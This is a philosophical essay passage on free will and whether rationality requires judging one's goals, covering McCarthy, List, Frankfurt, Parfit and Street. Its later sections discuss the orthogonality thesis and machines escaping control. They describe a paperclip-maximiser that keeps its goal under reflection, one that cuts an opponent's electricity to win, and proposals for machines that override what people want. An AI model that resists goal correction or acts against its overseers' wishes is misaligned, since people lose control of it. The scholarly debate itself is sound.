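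In *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will* (2007), Searle gives an example that also counts against step 2, though he uses it for another purpose. He wants another glass of wine, but he wants to be sober when he drives home. Each desire is a process in his brain, and the two are inconsistent. So a process in the brain can have physical causes and still stand in logical relations to other things.

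Searle was replying to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had made a related argument about scientists. Habermas thought that a neuroscientist who sets out to show that brain processes are deterministic has to treat her own investigation as free, so she would contradict herself if she concluded that nobody has free will. Searle agrees that she has to presuppose her freedom, but he sees no contradiction. He argues that a scientist studying colour vision can likewise presuppose that colours are real and conclude that they are an illusion. His example of a real contradiction of the kind Habermas had in mind is an order not to obey that very order. So even Searle, who thinks we can't escape presupposing freedom, denies that this shows we are free.

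### Greedy John

A machine can also treat several actions as open to it. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, argued that this is the most basic part of human free will and that a deterministic machine can have it. A system has simple deterministic free will if it works out its possible actions and their consequences, decides which action is preferable, and does it. McCarthy suggested the name "imitation free will" for readers who do not accept that this is real free will.

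McCarthy stated the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for describing how events change things. In this language, Result(a, s) is the situation that action a would produce in situation s. For an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, the theory consists of two formulas:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

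Under the first formula, the actor does whatever it chooses. Under the second, it chooses a1 if it prefers the situation a1 would produce, and a2 otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John. In situation S0, action A1 would leave John with $2 million and action A2 with $1 million. John prefers any situation in which he has more money to one in which he has less. The second formula implies that John chooses A1, and the first implies that he then does A1.

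The Result function covers both actions without settling which one John will do. John's theory of what he can do therefore branches, although the world doesn't. McCarthy thought we feel that we have free will because we use a branching theory like this and can introspect the stage at which we have identified our options. But a system can have simple deterministic free will without that feeling or any knowledge that it has choices.

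It may be impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has this kind of free will. A program for noughts and crosses usually compares its possible moves. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could instead store a move for each one in a table, and the program would play exactly the same games. For McCarthy, the program that compares moves has free will and the one that looks them up does not. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. A table for the full game would be impossibly large, so McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program must look ahead. Leela's network is hard to classify because it can choose a move in a single pass, as a table would, but seems to have learned to look ahead within that pass.

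People often lose this kind of freedom through practice, since training can replace a comparison of consequences with an automatic reaction. McCarthy also excludes reflexes, such as blinking when a twig comes near your eye, but he counts weighing whether to walk through the bushes as an exercise of free will.

McCarthy doubted that animals ordinarily compare the consequences of their actions, and he suggested a way to test apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus before it acts. With one baffle, it might just learn which way to move the lever for each setting, so McCarthy proposed using six baffles with two settings each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The ape would train on 32 of them and then face the other 32, of which it would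 get about 16 right by guessing. If it could do those 32 without further trial and error, he thought it would be reasonable to conclude that it could predict the bounces.

The apparatus would need careful design. If the prize always ended at the same last baffle, for example, the ape could learn a rule about that baffle and ignore the other five.

In McCarthy's theory, John can consider a worse option, A2, but he can't choose it while seeing that A1 is better. He can be wrong about what an action would produce, since McCarthy says that the situations an agent computes are only approximate. A system that fitted the formulas perfectly could therefore make mistakes, but it could not be weak-willed. To act against its own preference, as Leela's network did, it would have to depart from the formulas.

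The theory is also about choosing actions, not goals. It takes John's greed as given, so a system can have simple deterministic free will without forming goals or selecting among them.

### A program that could have castled

Searle would say that John could not have done A2, since his greed was enough to make him do A1. Dennett thought we can understand "could have" less strictly. His example was a deterministic chess program that could have castled but didn't.

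If we restart such a program in exactly the same state, it will never castle. But a programmer who asks whether it could have castled wants to know whether it would castle under slightly different conditions. She might change the position a little, or give the program another second to search. If it often castles then, it had the ability to castle and failed to use it. If someone had left castling out of the program, it wouldn't castle under any conditions, and it would be true that it couldn't have.

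In this sense, a deterministic agent can meet the requirement in step 1. A chess player who finds a winning sacrifice could have missed it, as we know from similar positions where she missed one. That seems enough to make finding it an achievement.

Searle would call this compatibilism, the view that we can have free will even if determinism is true, and he thinks it changes the subject. He says people who march with signs demanding freedom want fewer restrictions, not an end to causal laws. He accepts this as a proper use of the word but doesn't think it is the one that troubles us when we worry about free will. Mele complains that Searle excludes compatibilism by definition.

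Ted Honderich, a philosopher who defended determinism, thought that people have both ideas of freedom. One, which he called voluntariness, is acting from desires we accept and not under compulsion. The other, origination, is making a choice that nothing beforehand fixed. If he was right, both sides are talking about freedom, and the question is which idea of it rationality requires. We didn't need origination to assess the chess program's play. We assess people in much the same way, by considering what they do when their evidence, time or incentives are different, and nobody has ever tested whether a person returned to exactly the same state would choose differently.

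### List's conditions

List gives the permissive sense of "could have" a more precise basis. He thinks that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its intentional states make the difference to what it does. If a committee member hadn't intended to vote yes, she wouldn't have raised her arm, and in similar circumstances the same intention would make her raise it again.

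The second condition seems to conflict with determinism, but List thinks an action can be open at one level of description and fixed at another. Suppose a diner is hungry, has read the menu and likes pork and veal equally. Many brain states fit that psychological description, and some lead her to order pork and others veal. Her exact brain state allows only one order, but the psychological description allows both. List thinks the psychological level is the right one for questions about choice, because economists, historians and others explain people's choices at that level.

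A critic could say that both orders seem possible only because the description leaves something out, just as any card could be on top of a shuffled pack if we ignore how the cards are actually arranged. List could answer that the diner's exact brain state is too detailed to be the best explanation of what she ordered. Small changes in her neurons may make no difference to what she orders, while a change in her preferences would.

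To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether we explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. Contrary to McCarthy, he denies free will to a chess computer, because we can describe it as following a function that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice. But for the full game, nobody could write out that function move by move. We would have to describe how the program evaluates moves, and List acknowledges in a footnote that such a description might not eliminate choice. He also says that a system could qualify if it were too complex for any other explanation to be feasible, and a modern chess program may already be that complex.

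Unlike Searle, List doesn't think free will requires consciousness. He treats free will as something we can identify from the outside, whereas consciousness concerns what a system experiences.

### Voyager in Minecraft

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) built on List's theory and Dennett's work to argue that some existing programs have free will. One of his two examples was Voyager, which uses a large language model to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things. Voyager proposes its own next task, writes code to carry it out, and revises the code if the code fails. For example, if it has wood but no stone, it might propose making a wooden pickaxe, then revise its code because it first needs a crafting table.

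Voyager could plausibly meet the three conditions. It pursues the pickaxe as a goal, it could have chosen to hunt for food instead, and its choice of task affects what code it writes. Martela calls this functional free will, which he judges by observing what a system does. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude" that it has free will.

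His other example offers weaker support. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes it as a fictional killer drone with the cognitive function of today's unmanned aircraft. The drone can illustrate the conditions for free will, but nobody can examine it to check whether it meets them.

One might also deny that Voyager is an agent. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier questions whether language models are agents and proposes a narrower definition, on which things can be "up to" an agent. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should understand a robot's agency as part of a collaboration in which people initiate and supervise what it does. Voyager's designers do tell the language model to discover as many different things as possible, so it chooses its tasks in pursuit of a goal that someone else gave it. List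 replies to this kind of objection that a system can have free will while it is making choices, even if it does nothing until a person prompts it. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal.

List also mentions the objection that a language model's answers may not reflect stable beliefs, since it can answer differently when someone rewords a question. This objection matters less for Voyager than for a chatbot, because researchers could check what Voyager's stored tasks do. If they replaced "make a pickaxe" with "catch a fish" and Voyager went to the river, the stored task would be affecting its behaviour. The Sokoban researchers did something similar when they changed a program's plans.

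But if Voyager had free will in this sense, that wouldn't add much to the case for its rationality. A system that selects among goals and acts on its selection already comes close to meeting List's conditions, because it has more than one goal it could pursue and its selection directs what it does. Someone who accepts the sufficiency claim could therefore agree that rationality requires this kind of free will without changing their view much. Requiring Searle's kind would exclude far more systems, but nobody yet knows whether it would also exclude people.

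### Frankfurt's wanton

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) offers a more demanding idea of free will that doesn't depend on a gap in causes. People have desires about their desires, and Frankfurt holds that a person's will is free if she can have the will she wants. He compared two addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stop, and wants that desire to be the one that moves him. If the craving moves him instead, he takes the drug against his will. Frankfurt calls the other addict a "wanton" because he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

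Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can reason very well. A wanton drug addict could compare dealers' prices, work out how long his savings would last and avoid streets where the police patrol, all without having any view about what his will should be. So instrumental rationality, at least, doesn't seem to require free will in Frankfurt's sense.

Caring which desire he acts on even gives the unwilling addict another way to fail. He falls short of his own standard whenever he takes the drug, however cleverly he obtains it. The wanton has no standard for choosing between his desires, so he can't fail in that way. He can still fail in others, for example by spending all his money on the first day when he wanted it to last a week.

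The animal that kept turning back to the pond more or less served whichever desire was strongest, and we could still criticise it. The wanton may be open to criticism too, even if he seems never really to choose because he only serves his strongest desire. Frankfurt counted very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons.

As McCarthy's formulas describe him, greedy John is also a wanton, because he prefers more money but has no opinion about being greedy. A real John might understand both offers, want the larger sum, and still sign for the smaller one because he was in a hurry. He would have failed by his own standard whether or not he approved of his greed.

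## The argument that goals themselves need reasons

Greedy John makes a mistake when he signs for the smaller sum, but we can't use McCarthy's formulas to ask whether he should want money so much. Some philosophers think a theory of rationality has to cover this question.

Suppose a man's final goal is to count the blades of grass in every park in his city. He doesn't enjoy counting, nobody needs the number, and he doesn't expect to learn anything from it. He plans his routes well, buys a clicker to keep count, and leaves the larger parks until the days are longer. He forms subgoals, selects among them and acts on them, and he rarely makes a mistake. Many people would still say that something is wrong with his goal.

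The argument from such cases runs as follows:

1. A rational agent responds to the reasons that apply to it.
2. Some of these are intrinsic reasons, which count for or against a goal for its own sake, whether or not the agent already wants it.
3. A system can form goals, select among them and act on its selection without responding to any intrinsic reason.
4. So a system can meet all three conditions of the sufficiency claim without being rational.

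Step 3 is hard to deny. Step 1 is ambiguous, because an agent may fail to respond to a reason it could have noticed, or may be unable to notice such reasons at all. If the grass-counter could see that his project is pointless but doesn't, he is irrational. His case would be a counterexample to the stronger reading of the sufficiency claim, but not to the weaker one, which says only that he is open to assessment. To refute the weaker reading, a critic has to show that a system that can't consider intrinsic reasons isn't open to assessment. Most of the philosophical dispute has been about step 2.

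### Hume and Williams

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume denied that there are reasons of this kind. He thought reason can discover only what is true or false, and that a desire is neither. He compared being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall, which are conditions that don't represent anything the person could be wrong about. He concluded that reasoning can show us how to get what we want, but not what to want. He called reason "the slave of the passions", and said it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

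Hume allowed that we can loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to run from a burglar who is really a coat on a door. But he thought that, strictly speaking, only the belief is unreasonable. His view is hard to use in support of the sufficiency claim, because if no desire or action can be contrary to reason, neither a rat nor a person can be irrational. His followers usually add a requirement to take the means to one's ends, but Korsgaard argued that this can't be the only requirement.

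Bernard Williams defended a more flexible view in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could motivate her to do it. In his example, someone who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, because she wouldn't want to if she knew what it was. Williams also thought that deliberation can do more than correct mistakes and find means. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would be entertaining, and imagining a plan in detail can create a desire or destroy one.

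In Williams's view, the grass-counter can therefore reason about his goal. He might imagine himself at eighty with a cupboard full of notebooks and find that he no longer wants to keep counting. But if he imagined this clearly, considered everything else he cared about and still wanted to count, he would have no reason to stop.

Williams took another example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tells him he has a reason to join the army, because his ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if nothing Owen cares about could lead him to enlist, then he has no reason to. He argued that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that deliberation can't produce a new motive without starting from an existing one.

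A defender of intrinsic reasons can reply that deliberating well sometimes means noticing a reason one had missed. For example, a callous man may notice for the first time how much his jokes hurt his brother and decide to stop. Williams would ask whether the man would have stopped if he hadn't already cared about his brother at least a little. It is hard to think of a case that would settle the matter, because people nearly always care a little already about the person or thing in question.

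### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain or pleasure on any future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows the agony will hurt just as much. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as anyone would.

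This man might ask a surgeon to move an operation from 12:10 a.m. on Wednesday to 11:50 p.m. on Tuesday, and agree to go without an anaesthetic if the surgeon insisted. Parfit thought the man's preference was irrational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

Hume can't criticise this preference, since it rests on no false belief. On Williams's view, the answer depends on why the man wants to avoid pain on the other six days of the week. If he wants to avoid it because of how it feels, he could reason that pain on a Tuesday feels the same, and so come to care about that too. But if his basic desire is to avoid pain on days other than Tuesday, nothing in it would lead him to care about Tuesdays. He would then have no reason to avoid the agony, except perhaps to spare other people distress.

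Sharon Street defended the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She first separated two ways of imagining him. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting the operation he booked on Monday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, explains that this man's earlier and later selves are in conflict, and that the earlier ones plan to make the Tuesday self suffer. We can criticise him without appealing to intrinsic reasons, because he knowingly keeps making plans that he will hate. A Humean could make the same criticism of someone who always books early flights and always regrets them in the morning.

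To test whether there are intrinsic reasons, we need a coherent man. Street's coherent man doesn't change his mind when Tuesday begins. He goes through the operation without minding it and is glad on Wednesday that he chose it. She thinks he is very strange but isn't making a mistake, because what matters to an agent depends on what that agent values, and his choice doesn't conflict with anything he values. If he still seems irrational, we may be imagining someone like ourselves, who would beg the surgeon to stop.

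But the coherent man, unlike Parfit's, may not be in agony on Tuesday if he doesn't mind the pain, since minding it seems to be part of agony. People who have taken morphine sometimes report still feeling pain but no longer caring about it, and we don't think them irrational for that. So Street's defence may succeed by removing the agony that made the choice look bad.

The case is harder for Street if the man is still in agony but never regrets his choice. Suppose he screams on Tuesday and wants the pain to stop, but even then thinks he was right to prefer it to a mild headache on Wednesday. His judgements about what to choose never conflict. Parfit would say that he is plainly mistaken. Street could still say that our horror at his choice expresses what we value, and that he values something else. Anyone who accepts this reply has to accept that nothing is wrong with his judgement, even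 while he is in agony.

Whether Parfit or Street is right, the man isn't arational. Parfit can call him irrational only because standards of rationality apply to him, and Street compares his choices with his own values. His case therefore could undermine only the stronger reading of the sufficiency claim.

### Reasons that come from promises

Searle also thought that some reasons don't depend on what the agent wants. He attacked what he called the Classical Model of Rationality, which he summed up in six assumptions. One is that practical reasoning has to start from the agent's primary ends, which are not open to rational criticism. Tuomela doubts that anyone now holds all six, but this one is close to what Hume believed.

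Promising is Searle's main example of what he calls a desire-independent reason. Suppose you promise on Monday to go to a friend's party on Friday. By Friday you are tired and would rather stay at home, but you still have a reason to go. Recognising this reason may give you a desire to go, but the desire comes from the reason. If you were going for the music, your reason would come from your desire to hear it, and you would have no reason to go once you learned that the band had cancelled.

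Kaufmann (2005), in *Self-in-a-Vat*, explains that Searle distinguishes desire-independent reasons from desires and needs, which people share with other primates. Searle doesn't think chimpanzees can have such reasons. A chimpanzee can want to groom another on Friday, but it can't commit itself on Monday to doing so.

Searle didn't think this makes chimpanzees arational. *Rationality in Action* opens with the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiments on Tenerife, in which an ape reached some bananas by pushing a box underneath them and climbing up with a stick. Searle took this as an example of rational decision-making. He objected that many theories treat human rationality as just a more complicated version of the ape's. So even on his view, an agent can be rational in a limited way without responding to reasons independent of its desires.

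Kaufmann objects that Searle's account of desire-independent reasons is inconsistent. Searle thinks that agents create these reasons by freely committing themselves, but Kaufmann argues that something that depends on a person's decision can't be independent of that person. She thinks that obligations come from relationships between people. If you order a beer, you owe the price because a waiter serves you and there is a rule that customers pay, whatever you tell yourself. Searle could reply that a reason may depend on a choice when it begins but not on any desire afterwards, just as someone who chooses to jump into a river will then be wet whether or not they want to be.

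A bigger difficulty for the argument about goals is that a promise doesn't give anyone a new final goal. If you go to the party only because you promised, you needn't think the party worth going to for its own sake. Searle's argument about altruism would do more to support step 2. As Tuomela presents it, it goes roughly like this:

1. When I am in pain, I can say that I need help because I am in pain.
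2. I can add that because I need help, you have a reason to help me.
3. Words such as "pain" and "need" apply to everyone in the same way.
4. So when you are in pain and need help, I have a reason to help you.

Tuomela thinks the point about language contributes little to this argument, because the main claim is that needs create reasons for other people. This seems right. An egoist with a broken leg can refuse to take the second step. He can shout that he needs help, and hope that someone comes, without claiming that anyone has a reason to come. He then doesn't have to agree that other people's broken legs give him reasons. His position is consistent, though it may be an unpleasant way to live.

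*Rational action entails rational desire* (2003), a critical review of Searle's book, rejects his altruism argument and his general claim that the concept of rationality includes desire-independent reasons. It concludes that a theory of rational action should be based on rational desire. This view drops desire-independent reasons but still requires more than the sufficiency claim does, because a desire could be irrational even if the agent served it perfectly. Whether defenders of the sufficiency claim could accept it depends on what makes a desire rational. They could if the desire only has to survive full information and clear thinking, since Williams requires almost as much. But if its object has to be worth wanting, the view reintroduces intrinsic reasons.

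### Reasoning about what to live for

We may be able to choose final ends by reasoning even if there are no intrinsic reasons, as David Schmidtz argued in the 1990s. He pointed out that some of our ends are to acquire other ends, and he called ends of this kind "maieutic", after the Greek word for midwifery. A student who wants to settle on a career has such an end. She achieves it when she decides to become a doctor and comes to care about medicine for its own sake.

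The doctor chose medicine as a means of settling on a career, but practising it isn't a subgoal of that end. She has already settled on a career, and may have forgotten that she was ever undecided. So ordinary means-end reasoning has given her a new final end.

The student could also have settled on a career by tossing a coin. If all that matters is having a career to pursue, medicine is no better than counting grass. Schmidtz can answer that the student has many ends, such as earning a living and not being bored, and that some careers fit them better than others. But this makes the quality of her choice depend on ends she already has, and a critic can ask for reasons for those too. The regress of criteria therefore returns, though it is a less serious problem for Schmidtz than for someone who claims an agent can choose all its ends without already having any.

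Harry Frankfurt offered another way to compare final ends in "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992). Philosophers usually say that means are valuable because of the ends they serve. Frankfurt noticed that final ends are also useful as means, because they give us worthwhile things to do. Someone with no final ends would have no reason to do anything, and would be bored and idle.

Suppose a retired man could devote himself either to restoring a neglected garden or to hoping that a distant star won't explode. He might think the star's survival matters more, but he can do nothing for it, while the garden would give him years of digging, planning and reading. On Frankfurt's view, this is a reason to make the garden his end. The view also counts against an end he could reach by pressing a button, since that would give him almost nothing to do.

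People probably can't adopt an end just because having it would be good for them. The man can't start loving roses by deciding that this would be useful, but he can plant some and see whether he comes to care about them. Adopting an end might be easier for a program, since it could perhaps write a new goal into its own memory, but it would need a criterion for choosing the goal.

Schmidtz and Frankfurt help the defender of the sufficiency claim in one respect. They describe how an agent can form and choose final ends by reasoning, and neither account requires reasons that are independent of everything the agent cares about. But most of the systems considered so far can't reason about their ends in this way. The rat, for example, comes to value a new food by eating it, and it never considers whether having that goal would be good for it.

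### Could an intelligent machine have any goal at all?

The dispute about reasons for goals has a counterpart in arguments about artificial intelligence. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Chess programs illustrate the idea on a small scale, since they differ greatly in strength but share the same goal. Bostrom thought that an extremely intelligent machine could aim only to count grains of sand or make paperclips.

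Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to find good means to an end. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote a note in which he says that the thesis can draw support from Hume but doesn't presuppose Hume's view. Bostrom also explained that his thesis was about intelligence and not rationality because some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding. He gave Parfit's view of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays as an example.

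*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the same man to argue against Bostrom. It claims that if the man were fully rational, he would come to care about his pains equally on every day, and that a machine far more intelligent than any human should similarly see through pointless goals. The first claim is Parfit's view. The second assumes that a machine very good at finding means would also be good at judging ends, which is what Bostrom doubted.

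*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a different complaint, that people wrongly infer from the claim that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal that there is a substantial chance it will have a dangerous one. Only the possibility matters for the sufficiency claim, because if a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible at all, we can ask whether it would be rational.

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for the danger of such machines uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that machines may become superintelligent and escape our control, they mean general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds and more. But they mean only instrumental intelligence when they say that intelligence can go with any goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone whose parents brought her up to count grains of sand could come to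 doubt that it was worth doing. A machine that surpassed people in everything should also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that thinks of switching off its opponent's electricity to win a board game is already behaving like the general, because it has stopped treating the board as the whole problem. They ask why it would not then also think that some things are more important than winning.

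The comparison with a general doesn't quite apply to final goals, however. The general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, so winning the battle was only a subgoal. To reflect on a final goal, she would have to ask whether the war is worth winning.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a machine could reflect on its final goal and still keep it. Suppose a machine that wants only to make paperclips considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It needs a criterion for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will produce more paperclips, so it keeps that goal. Häggström imagines one kind of exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and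 promises a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Müller and Cannon object that people who believe an intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal allow the machine some thoughts and arbitrarily deny it others. Häggström answers that a machine may be able to consider a claim without accepting it. His example is that greater intelligence doesn't make it easier to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for making paperclips", the claim that preserving ecosystems is better is false, and the machine is right to reject it.

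This answer assumes that "better" has to mean better by the machine's own goal, and Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular. He lists three things that would have to be true for every sufficiently intelligent machine to act morally: an objectively true morality exists, any such machine could learn it, and learning it would compel the machine to act on it. He is sceptical that all three are true.

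The argument that goals need reasons doesn't require all three. Suppose there are objective reasons against covering the world in paperclips, and the machine could learn about them, but knowing about them wouldn't motivate it to stop. The machine would go on making paperclips, as Häggström predicts. Parfit could still call it irrational, and he would have a stronger case than if the machine had been unable to learn about the reasons. So whether a machine with pointless goals is rational is a separate question from whether intelligence leads to good behaviour.

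### Machines that respond to reasons

Some philosophers think that we should build machines that respond to reasons for goals. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, start from a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He criticised the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people often specify the wrong one. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then his food did too. Russell's machine would instead be uncertain about what people want and keep trying to find out, so it would have an incentive to ask before acting.

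Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but that it doesn't go far enough, because people can want bad or pointless things. If a city wanted to know how many blades of grass it had, Russell's machine would help count them. They think a machine should be able to judge for itself which ends are good, and that it isn't really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do. They don't claim that machines could be autonomous in Kant's sense, which requires a kind of freedom that machines may never have.

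It is unclear how anyone would build this machine. Its designers would have to give it some way of recognising good reasons. If they wrote it a list of good ends, it would be pursuing a fixed objective again. They might instead give it initial values and let it revise them through reasoning, as someone brought up in a religion may later reason her way out of it. Its final values would then depend on its initial values, what it learned and how it reasoned.

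To consider whether machines with different initial values would end up with the same ones, Häggström suggests imagining a machine's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the machine revises it. If Bostrom is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If the demanding condition Häggström describes holds, every machine's point ends up in the same place. There could also be a few resting places, and the one a machine reaches would depend on where it started.

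Researchers could partly test this by building such machines and comparing their values. If machines that began by caring about very different things all came to oppose cruelty, that would be interesting, but it wouldn't prove that there are intrinsic reasons against cruelty. The machines might all have learned from books by people who opposed it, and they could have picked up the same mistakes from those books.

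*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) combines two ideas that other writers treat as rivals. Sekatskaya says that many animals are rational to the extent that they have aims, such as food, safety and mating, and try to achieve them. She describes responsiveness to reasons as a more specific capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons. In her view, an agent is responsive enough if, in at least some other situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it.

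By this standard, she thinks, current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. A model that has to be both honest and helpful about a friend's mediocre novel must weigh how much of the truth to tell, because it can't just apply a rule. This shows at most that the model can weigh considerations it was trained to treat as important. The grass-counter can do that too when he decides between an accurate count and a quick one. To show responsiveness to intrinsic reasons, the model would have to judge whether honesty is worth caring about, and that judgement would have to affect what it did.

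### Is the dispute about a word?

Sekatskaya calls goal-seeking animals rational, and Searle does too, with reservations. Tomasello uses the word only for animals that can evaluate their own decisions. The three might agree about everything a squirrel can do and disagree only about whether to call it rational, which would make their dispute verbal.

We can find out how much of the dispute is verbal by setting aside the word "rational". Let's say that an agent is *competent* if it forms goals, selects among them and takes suitable means to them, and *sensible* if it also responds to intrinsic reasons for and against its final goals. The rat, at least before its lever-pressing becomes a habit, is competent but not sensible, and so is Bostrom's paperclip-maker. Defenders and critics of the sufficiency claim can agree that competence isn't enough to make an agent sensible, and that a competent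 agent does something that a heart or a thermostat doesn't. If "rational" is just another word for "competent" or "sensible", the two sides have little left to argue about in the cases of the rat and the paperclip-maker.

But changing the words doesn't settle every disagreement. Parfit and Street would still disagree about the man who prefers agony on a Tuesday, because they disagree about whether intrinsic reasons exist. Parfit thinks this man isn't sensible. Street would say that nobody can be sensible in this sense, because there are no intrinsic reasons to respond to.

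Philosophers would still disagree about whether an agent can be competent without being sensible. If Raz is right that having an end involves believing it worth having, an agent that never considers what is worth having doesn't really have ends, so it can't be competent at pursuing them. Someone who thinks a rat has the goal of getting food and can fail to reach it through its own mistake has to reject Raz's view of ends, at least for rats. It would also remain unclear whether an increasingly competent agent will eventually become sensible, as Müller and Cannon expect.

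The answers can make a practical difference. Suppose the man asks a dentist to treat him next Tuesday without an anaesthetic, to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. A dentist who agrees with Parfit will think he is making a mistake, and may try to talk him out of it even if he has never regretted such a choice. A dentist who agrees with Street may refuse because she can't bear to hurt him, but if she is sure that he won't change his mind in the chair, she can't tell him that he has overlooked a reason.
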